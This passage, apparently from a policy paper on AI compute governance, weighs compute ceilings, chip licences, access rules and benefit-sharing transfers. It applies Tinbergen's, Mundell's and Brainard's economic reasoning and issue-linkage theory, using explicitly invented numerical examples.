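| Cloud time | 50 million H100-hours | 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, any unused time |
| Model credits | A year's use for 460,000 people | None directly | Yes, any unused credits |
| Cash | $216 for each of those people | Depends on what sellers will supply | Not after payment |

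None of these would pay for a frontier model of late 2026, which might take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. But a single training run could reach 11 times MIRI's proposed ceiling on the chips, or 71 times on the cloud time. Cloud time allows the larger run because the recipient can use it all at once, but the host could notice such a job and refuse it. The chips would be better value for a recipient that could power them for five years, since they would then provide nearly three times as many hours as the cloud time.

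A recipient could use model credits for distillation, training a competitor on the model's answers, even though credits look like the safest option. At the assumed price, $100 million buys 5.6 trillion tokens of answers, more than a third of the size of a 15-trillion-token training set. The recipient would still need chips for the training, and the company supplying the model might notice the unusual pattern of use. Spreading the credits among many ordinary users makes distillation less likely.

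Cash could pay for any of these, though a government could buy chips with it only if American export rules allowed the sale. In the poorest countries, $216 would be at least 19 per cent of average annual income, and many people would probably rather have the money than a year of model credits. Giving the money to charities might do even more good. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has found some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, more cost-effective than cash grants.

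For a country that wants independence, chips and cash are better than credits, which end when the donor stops paying. But chips eventually need replacing, and cash gives a country independence only if it can choose between suppliers. Training local engineers and adapting open models may give a small country more control for the same money, since it could then change suppliers without rebuilding all its systems. A donor worried about recipients training dangerous models would also have less reason to object to an engineering course than to a shipment of thousands of chips.

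### Whether sharing deepens dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing is likely to strengthen the United States and China instead of the countries it is meant to help. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security and use access to win allies. Earlier promises to share benefits give poorer countries little reason for confidence. Many have supplied genetic resources for medical research without receiving a fair share of the resulting products, and they have gained little from the UN's principle that space exploration should benefit everyone.

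A donor can create dependence gradually. A health service might start using a free foreign model, dismiss staff and redesign its work around the software. The donor could then threaten to cut off access unless the government supported an unrelated policy. If the donor withdrew the model, the service might be worse off than if it had never accepted it. Dennis and colleagues also describe a more direct tactic: a powerful country restricts a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to relax the restrictions in return for concessions.

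One reply is that a government that turns down subsidised access will probably buy the same model at full price, and its hospitals will depend on the supplier just as much. Whether a scheme increases that reliance depends largely on its conditions. A requirement to use only the donor's cloud service, or a ban on developing competing models, would make it harder for the country to leave the supplier. Without such conditions, the subsidy might let the country save money for its own AI projects.

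Rivalry between the United States and China may also help recipients, because each has reason to offer better terms than the other. Wiaterek and Snoeij instead emphasise the danger that countries will have to choose sides. A government could protect itself by designing public services to work with several models and keeping a downloaded model in reserve. This would cost more than relying on a single supplier, and a poor country might need help paying for it.

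The conflict with safety is harder to resolve because the powers that make hosted compute safer also let the host put pressure on the recipient. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that even conditions sincerely meant for safety can undermine self-determination. Donors could limit the problem by keeping these powers only over compute that could support a large training run. They have much less reason to demand control over money, small models, internet connections or training for engineers.

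Wiaterek and Snoeij want developing countries to use the bargaining power they already have instead of waiting for generous terms. They suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand both access to frontier models and the means to develop its own. Most countries have much less to offer a technology company and would probably have to negotiate as a group. India might also accept a good deal for itself alone, unless its neighbours could offer it something in return for including them.

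## How the instruments affect one another

A country that negotiates for chips, model access and money together asks other governments to adjust several instruments at once, and each adjustment changes the effects of the other instruments. The table compares the seven cases by what policymakers would set, their goal in setting it and who would decide.

| Instrument | Quantity set | Main target | Other targets claimed | Who decides |
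|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty ceiling | 10^24 FLOP per training run | Preventing superintelligence | A hope of shared benefits, in the preamble | A council led by the United States and China |
| AI Futures Project's compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Slower capability research | More safety research | The US government, with outside auditors |
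| Plan A's permits | Chips and robots, growing at most fourfold a year | A pace of change people can cope with | A citizen's dividend | Participating governments |
| US chip licences | Chips per buyer, product or data centre | National security | Market share, revenue, trade concessions | The Commerce Department and the White House |
| Public computing programmes | Computing hours per award | Wider participation | Competitiveness, independence, better science | Science agencies and EuroHPC JU |
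| Chips for Peace | Chips and benefits for each member, with no figures yet | Safe frontier development in every member country | Fair distribution | Member governments |
| Windfall Clause | 1% to 50% of profits above 0.1% of world output | Sharing extreme profits | A better reputation for companies that sign | Company boards |

The US government would take part in the decision in six of the seven cases. It could easily end up running a ceiling, an access rule and a transfer at once, through offices that each consider only their own target.

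### A worked example with three instruments

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the world's largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, ten developers can train a model near the legal limit, and AI companies share $20 billion a year with the public. Governments want to cut the largest run to 10^26 FLOP, raise the number of capable developers to 17, and raise the shared income to $50 billion.

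The three instruments are a compute ceiling, an access rule and a transfer. Each step of the ceiling divides the legal limit by ten. Each step of the access rule reserves another 100,000 H100-equivalents for newcomers. Each step of the transfer adds one percentage point to a levy on AI sales, and governments pay out the revenue to households. The table shows the effect of one step of each instrument.

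| | Ceiling | Access rule | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (powers of ten) | −1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Capable developers | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Income shared ($ billion a year) | −8 | +1 | +10 |

A lower cap lets two more developers afford to train at the permitted frontier, but weaker models earn less money to share. Reserving chips for newcomers also adds developers and a little income, but it spreads chips over more sites, where inspectors may miss a violation. The largest run anyone carries out, legally or not, therefore grows by a factor of about 1.8.

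If c, a and t are the steps of ceiling, access and transfer, and the effects simply add up, the three targets give three equations:

−c + 0.25a = −1

2c + 2a = 7

−8c + a + 10t = 30.

The levy does not appear in the first two equations, so they determine c and a. The first gives c = 1 + 0.25a. Substituting this into the second gives 2 + 2.5a = 7, so a is 2 and c is 1.5. The third equation then gives t = 4.

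Governments should therefore reserve 200,000 chips, add four percentage points to the levy and cut the legal limit by a factor of about 32, to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a third of the largest training run they are willing to tolerate, because they expect some evasion.

If the three offices ignored one another, the safety office would tighten the ceiling by one step, the industry office would reserve 350,000 chips and the treasury would add three points to the levy. The largest run would fall by only a quarter, to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. There would be 19 capable developers instead of 17, and shared income would be $4.5 billion below the target.

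### When two instruments become one

Suppose governments drop the limit on individual runs, so that they control run size only by capping the number of chips and widen access only by allocating chips within that cap. Withholding 100,000 chips then cuts the largest run by a factor of about three and removes two capable developers, while releasing the same number has the opposite effect on both.

The two offices still have separate policies on paper, but every combination of those policies moves the size of the largest run and the number of capable developers in the same direction. Withholding 200,000 chips would bring the largest run down to 10^26 FLOP and leave only six capable developers. No combination can reduce the largest run and also add developers, which is why Tinbergen's rule counts only independent instruments.

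Near-duplicates are almost as bad. If releases favour newcomers slightly, so that each adds 2.1 developers instead of two, the equations do have a solution, which is to withhold 11.2 million chips and release 11 million. Even if governments could do this, a small error in the 2.1 estimate would put the result far off target. If each release really added 2.05 developers, the same settings would produce between 11 and 12 capable developers instead of 17.

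The Biden administration's country allocations came close to this case. A larger allocation for Poland would have supported both more Polish developers and a larger Polish training run, and American officials could not have controlled the two separately.

Governments can recover the lost instrument by setting the size of each developer's allocation as well as the total. A million H100s make 10 allocations of 100,000 or 20 of 50,000, so the same chips can support twice as many developers with runs half as large. This works only if developers cannot pool their chips or train for longer, so a licence limit on the compute used in each run would be more reliable.

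### Where the instruments conflict

A ceiling creates a scarcity rent for companies that already have models above it. Suppose an incumbent can serve a customer for $6, and competition would have held the price at $7, but the ceiling keeps rivals out and lets the company charge $10. A $3 levy would leave it the $1 profit it would have made under competition, so it would still have a reason to serve customers. In principle a transfer can recover the rent without disturbing the ceiling, but officials have to guess how much of the price is rent. The company can also spend up to $3 per customer lobbying against the levy and against any access rule that would help new rivals.

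Wider access to chips gives inspectors more sites to check. If each site has a 1 per cent chance each year of hiding a violation, and the sites are independent, ten sites give about a 10 per cent chance that at least one does. With 100 sites, the chance is 63 per cent. Small sites can do less harm, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance. But a policy that aims to create capable developers has to give them more than small-scale computing, so inspectors would still need to check their sites.

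Remote access avoids much of this conflict, because a thousand universities can rent time in ten data centres. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international cooperation in overseeing compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits in chip distribution. These findings would suit a scheme in which countries apply common checks to cloud companies but each country decides which of its users get computing time.

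A tighter ceiling can also reduce the gains available for sharing just when governments need more of them. Suppose ten countries like the one in the earlier participation test must join, and AI companies can spare $60 billion a year under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, $50 billion under 10^24 and $40 billion under 10^23.

| Ceiling | Needed for ten countries | Available | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $20 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
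| 10^24 FLOP | $45 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 10^23 FLOP | $72.5 billion | $40 billion | −$32.5 billion |

On these figures, AI profits could pay for the middle ceiling but not the tightest one, 10^23 FLOP. Governments that wanted the tightest ceiling would have to use ordinary taxes or persuade the ten countries that the danger was greater than they thought. The loss of income may be smaller than estimated if companies can still find many new uses for models of the permitted size, as Plan A predicts.

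Revenue gives governments a reason to loosen limits, but the strength of that incentive depends on the type of charge. A percentage of sales, like the American duty on H200s, brings in more with every chip officials approve, provided the price doesn't fall. With an auction, issuing more permits raises revenue only up to a point, which was six permits in the earlier example. A government could remove the incentive by fixing the total it collects each year, say at $10 billion, and dividing the bill among developers in proportion to their compute. Doubling the cap would then halve the charge per chip and bring in no extra revenue.

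### Where they support one another

Sharing benefits can persuade countries to accept limits, which is its purpose in Chips for Peace. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing may increase recipients' support for the governance rules that leading AI countries favour.

A cap on the size of training runs can make public computing programmes more useful, because the largest runs would stop outgrowing the programmes' machines. A completed medium-sized European gigafactory could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days. If that were the legal limit, its users could match the largest run of any developer in the world for as long as the chips worked. Without a limit, a frontier run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP would take the same site more than four years. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, a frontier run one year later would take it 21 years.

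One chip registry could serve all three kinds of instrument. It would record each advanced chip's serial number, type, owner and location. Inspectors could add up the chips at a site to see whether it could have carried out a forbidden run. Licensing officers could check that a buyer still had the chips it ordered. A country promised 10,000 chips could confirm that the chips had arrived, and a fund could charge each company according to its computing power. All three kinds of instrument work badly without a registry, though the registry is not itself an instrument in Tinbergen's sense, because it changes nothing until someone acts on the information.

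Using the registry to collect money could make it less accurate, though, by giving owners a reason to hide chips. If owners paid $1,000 a year for each registered chip, hiding 10,000 chips would save them $10 million a year, and inspectors would not know about a cluster large enough to pass MIRI's ceiling in a few days. Governments could instead charge the manufacturer when the chip leaves the factory, so the eventual owner would save nothing by not registering it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring compute can leak strategic and commercial information, so each office should see only the part of the record it needs.

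### Matching each instrument to a target

Tinbergen's rule covers how many instruments a government needs, but not which office should use each one. Three strands of economics bear on that question and on whether to separate the instruments. None of them is about AI, so applying them to compute is an inference.

Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy for Internal and External Stability*, considered a country that will not change its exchange rate or restrict trade. The country has two targets (full employment without inflation and a balance of payments in equilibrium) and two instruments (the interest rate and the government's budget surplus). Raising either instrument reduces domestic spending and therefore imports. A higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so relative to its effect on employment, it affects the balance of payments more than a higher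 budget surplus does.

Suppose a country has full employment but a balance-of-payments deficit. If the finance ministry closes the deficit by raising the budget surplus, people lose their jobs. The central bank then cuts interest rates to restore employment, capital leaves the country, and the deficit comes back larger. Each round moves the budget surplus and the interest rate further from where they should be.

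If they swap jobs, the central bank raises interest rates to close the deficit, and the ministry restores employment by cutting taxes or spending more. A smaller deficit then reappears, and after several rounds the country reaches both targets. Mundell concluded that governments should pair policies with "the objectives on which they have the most influence".

The same thing happens in the invented compute example. The ratio of the ceiling's effect on the largest run to its effect on the number of developers is four times the same ratio for the access rule. A safety office uses the ceiling to control the largest run, and an industry office uses the access rule to control the number of developers. Neither office knows the other's plans.

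| Round | Ceiling (steps) | Access rule (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 2.03 |
| Solution | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The offices get close to the right settings in three rounds without solving any equations. If the pairing is reversed, an export office tries to shrink the largest run by taking 400,000 chips away from smaller developers, and the industry office makes up for the loss by tightening the ceiling 7.5 steps. The largest run is now far too small, so the export office releases three million chips, the industry office loosens the ceiling by 30 steps, and the corrections keep growing fourfold. Real officials would stop long before this, but they might well conclude that the instruments did not work, when the problem was which office used which instrument.

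On this reasoning, a government that wants smaller training runs should limit the runs themselves and use access rules to decide who can build AI. But the United States cannot cap Chinese training runs without China's agreement, so withholding chips may be its best way to limit them. That reason doesn't apply at home, where Congress could cap the size of runs directly without taking chips from universities.

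The objectives assigned to each instrument also change over time. Cobham (2024), reviewing the first 25 years of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, describes how the Bank came across other possible objectives and looked for more instruments. He argues that the committee's role needs to be somewhat redefined. American chip licensing has similarly taken on extra objectives, but much faster.

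### Using several instruments when their effects are uncertain

Mundell assumed that each policy's effects were known. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found that officials who are unsure how strongly the economy will respond should generally use all their instruments, even if they have only one target.

He is better known for advising policymakers to do less. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) explains that the more a policymaker uses an uncertain instrument, the more the result varies. It can be worth falling a little short on average to reduce the risk of a large miss.

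Both results follow from a short calculation. Suppose a government wants to cut the largest run by one power of ten. One step of the ceiling achieves this on average, but the effect has a standard deviation of half a power of ten. If the government tightens the ceiling by x steps, the average squared miss is

(x − 1)² + 0.25x².

The first term is the average shortfall and the second is the variability. The total is smallest, at 0.20, when x is 0.8. If the government adds a second measure with the same average effect and equal but independent uncertainty, it should use 0.44 steps of each. The average squared miss then falls to 0.11, because the two measures are unlikely to fall short at the same time.

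The two measures need to be independent. If both rely on the same registry, any hidden chips it misses will escape both, and the second measure will add nothing. A ceiling enforced by counting chips therefore needs to be paired with a measure that does not depend on the count, such as tests of finished models or limits on research methods. MIRI's draft combines a ceiling with a research ban, though the reason for doing so was algorithmic progress.

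Brainard's advice to do less applies less well here, since it assumes that overshooting and undershooting the target are equally bad. If each step of the ceiling is equally likely to cut the largest run by half a power of ten or by one and a half, the average and spread are the same as before, but the best setting depends on whether the government is more worried about cutting too much or too little.

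| How the government weighs mistakes | Best setting (steps) | Legal limit divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Too large a cut is ten times worse | 0.68 | 5 |
| Both are equally bad | 0.80 | 6 |
| Too small a cut is ten times worse | 1.37 | 23 |

MIRI, which fears human extinction, would choose something like the last row. The Institute for Progress, which worries about delaying growth and medical treatments, might prefer the first row. Each can cite uncertainty about the instrument to support a different setting, so that uncertainty does not settle their disagreement.

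Banque de France points out that Brainard's argument applies only to uncertainty about the instrument's effect, not to uncertainty about the state of the economy. Uncertainty about how well a compute ceiling would be obeyed therefore gives a government Brainard's reason for a milder ceiling, but uncertainty about how dangerous a 10^26 FLOP model would be does not.

Caution can also backfire when people anticipate it. In work that Banque de France describes, a central bank that responds timidly to inflation lets expectations of inflation rise. It can then have to raise interest rates as far as a bolder bank would have, with inflation further from its target. Developers who expected a ceiling to tighten slowly might similarly buy extra chips and bring their largest runs forward. A government could limit this by announcing each new ceiling on the day it takes effect.

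### Why governments may still have to bundle

Instruments that work well together help only if governments adopt them, and negotiating them as a package can make that more likely. Suppose a compute ceiling benefits the United States by 5 units and harms a chip-importing country by 2, while sharing chips harms the United States by 1 and benefits the importer by 4. If the measures were negotiated separately, the importer would reject the ceiling and the United States would refuse to share chips. Together, they leave the United States better off by 4 and the importer by 2. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) uses the theory of exchange to explain how such linkage lets countries reach more agreements that benefit both sides.

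Some historical evidence suggests that linking issues in a negotiation helps produce agreement. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. Because the study includes failed negotiations, it is better evidence than a list of treaties with trade clauses. But governments may have offered trade mainly where they already expected to agree, and matching similar negotiations can only partly correct for that. Two governments negotiating an alliance also had an easier task than dozens negotiating over AI.

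*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), a survey of economic models, describes three forms of linkage. Countries can settle several issues in one negotiation, use the benefits of one agreement to draw others into a second, or punish a violation of one agreement under another. Chips for Peace would use all three. Using chips to draw countries in looks especially promising, because suppliers can deny chips to countries that don't join, whereas every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it joins. Conconi reports that economists have similarly proposed linking environmental agreements, which suffer from free riders, to trade agreements, which can exclude them.

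Linked punishment is riskier. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 2001) shows how it can transfer "slack" enforcement power from one issue to another. Slack is the amount by which the expected punishment on an issue exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a country would gain 4 by cheating on a chip agreement and lose 10 when the others retaliated. If it cheated on a separate ceiling agreement, it would gain 7 and lose only 3, so it would break that agreement. If cheating on either agreement ended both, the country would gain at most 11 and lose 13, so it would comply with both.

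If the country develops its own chips, it loses 7 instead of 10 when the chip agreement ends. The chip agreement would survive alone, since 7 is more than the 4 the country would gain by cheating on it. If the agreement is linked to the ceiling, it collapses, because the country gains 11 by cheating on both and loses only 10. Conconi cites a model by Nuno Limão in which linking unrelated issues strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Linkage adds enforcement power only under some conditions, such as when progress on one issue makes progress on the other more valuable.

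Outsiders may also suffer. In another of Limão's models, a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for cooperation on labour or environmental standards. The large country then has a reason to raise tariffs on everyone else, because this makes its offer more attractive. Members of a chip agreement could similarly be tempted to tighten export controls on non-members more than safety requires.

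The order in which issues are negotiated can decide who gains. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which exporters of polluting goods prefer to secure free trade before discussing pollution, since this strengthens their position in the later talks. By the same logic, chip importers should want guaranteed supplies before they discuss a ceiling on compute, and the United States should want to settle both together. The United States gave up some of the advantage of linking them, though perhaps not much, when it licensed H200 sales to China without asking for restraint in AI development.

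Large packages also take longer to negotiate and tend to fill up with unenforceable promises. In a comparison that Conconi cites, 14 EU trade agreements contained almost four times as many commitments outside the World Trade Organization's remit as 14 American ones, but many of the EU commitments were not legally enforceable. A benefit-sharing article that specified neither an amount nor a recipient would also be unenforceable.

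Bundling and separation are compatible because they apply at different stages. A treaty can win signatures by requiring every member to accept a ceiling, an access rule and a payment scheme together. It can then have a different body adjust each one, so that the bodies can still pursue separate targets.

### Rules for keeping the settings apart

Separate bodies should set the ceiling, decide who gets access, and make the payments. The body that sets the ceiling should have no commercial mandate and no budget that depends on sales. A licensing office should handle access, and a fund should handle payments. In Spagnolo's model, giving different issues to independent agencies makes cooperation between countries easier because a government can no longer break all its promises at once. The effect is stronger when the agreement also links punishments. In the model, a law requiring parliament to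 approve any change to an agency's mandate is enough to make its independence credible. In practice, an agency can be less independent than that. For example, other parts of the government wrote the remote-access rule for the Commerce Department.

Separate bodies still need to share the chip registry and tell one another about planned changes. The offices in the Mundell example corrected one another's side effects only after several rounds, and a government may not want to wait that long while someone trains a dangerous model.

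Governments should also ring-fence the revenue, but that will not achieve much by itself. If all the permit money went to a fund for poorer countries, those countries would have as much reason as any treasury to want the cap that raised the most. Payments should therefore depend as little as possible on the current year's cap. If the fund paid out the average of its last five years' receipts, a fall in annual revenue from $36 billion to $27 billion would reduce payments by $1.8 billion in the first year instead of $9 billion. A fixed total charge would remove the link, though developers might then pay too little in good years and too much in bad ones.

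The instruments need separate review dates because they go out of date at different speeds. Even a ceiling reviewed every six months becomes about 1.7 times looser between reviews at the pace of algorithmic progress MIRI assumes. Companies building data centres need access rules that last several years, and poorer countries cannot plan a health service around payments that might change every six months. Sastry and colleagues recommend revisiting controls on computing technology periodically, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* advises frequent reviews and a clear statement of each rule's purpose.

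The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows the danger of not updating a rule. It banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit. These were legal, and the Soviet Union and the United States did not agree on a better definition until 1979. A ceiling that counts only training compute has a similar gap if developers gain dangerous abilities by running permitted models for longer. A reviewer would have grounds to close that gap if their instructions stated the ceiling's purpose as well as its number.

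If all three reviews fell on the same day, negotiators could trade a looser ceiling for larger payments. If the dates were staggered, recipients would know their payments were safe until the next payment review, so they would lose nothing immediately by supporting a tighter ceiling. Changing one setting at a time would also let officials measure its effect on the largest run, the number of developers and the income shared, and replace the invented figures in the matrix with those measurements.
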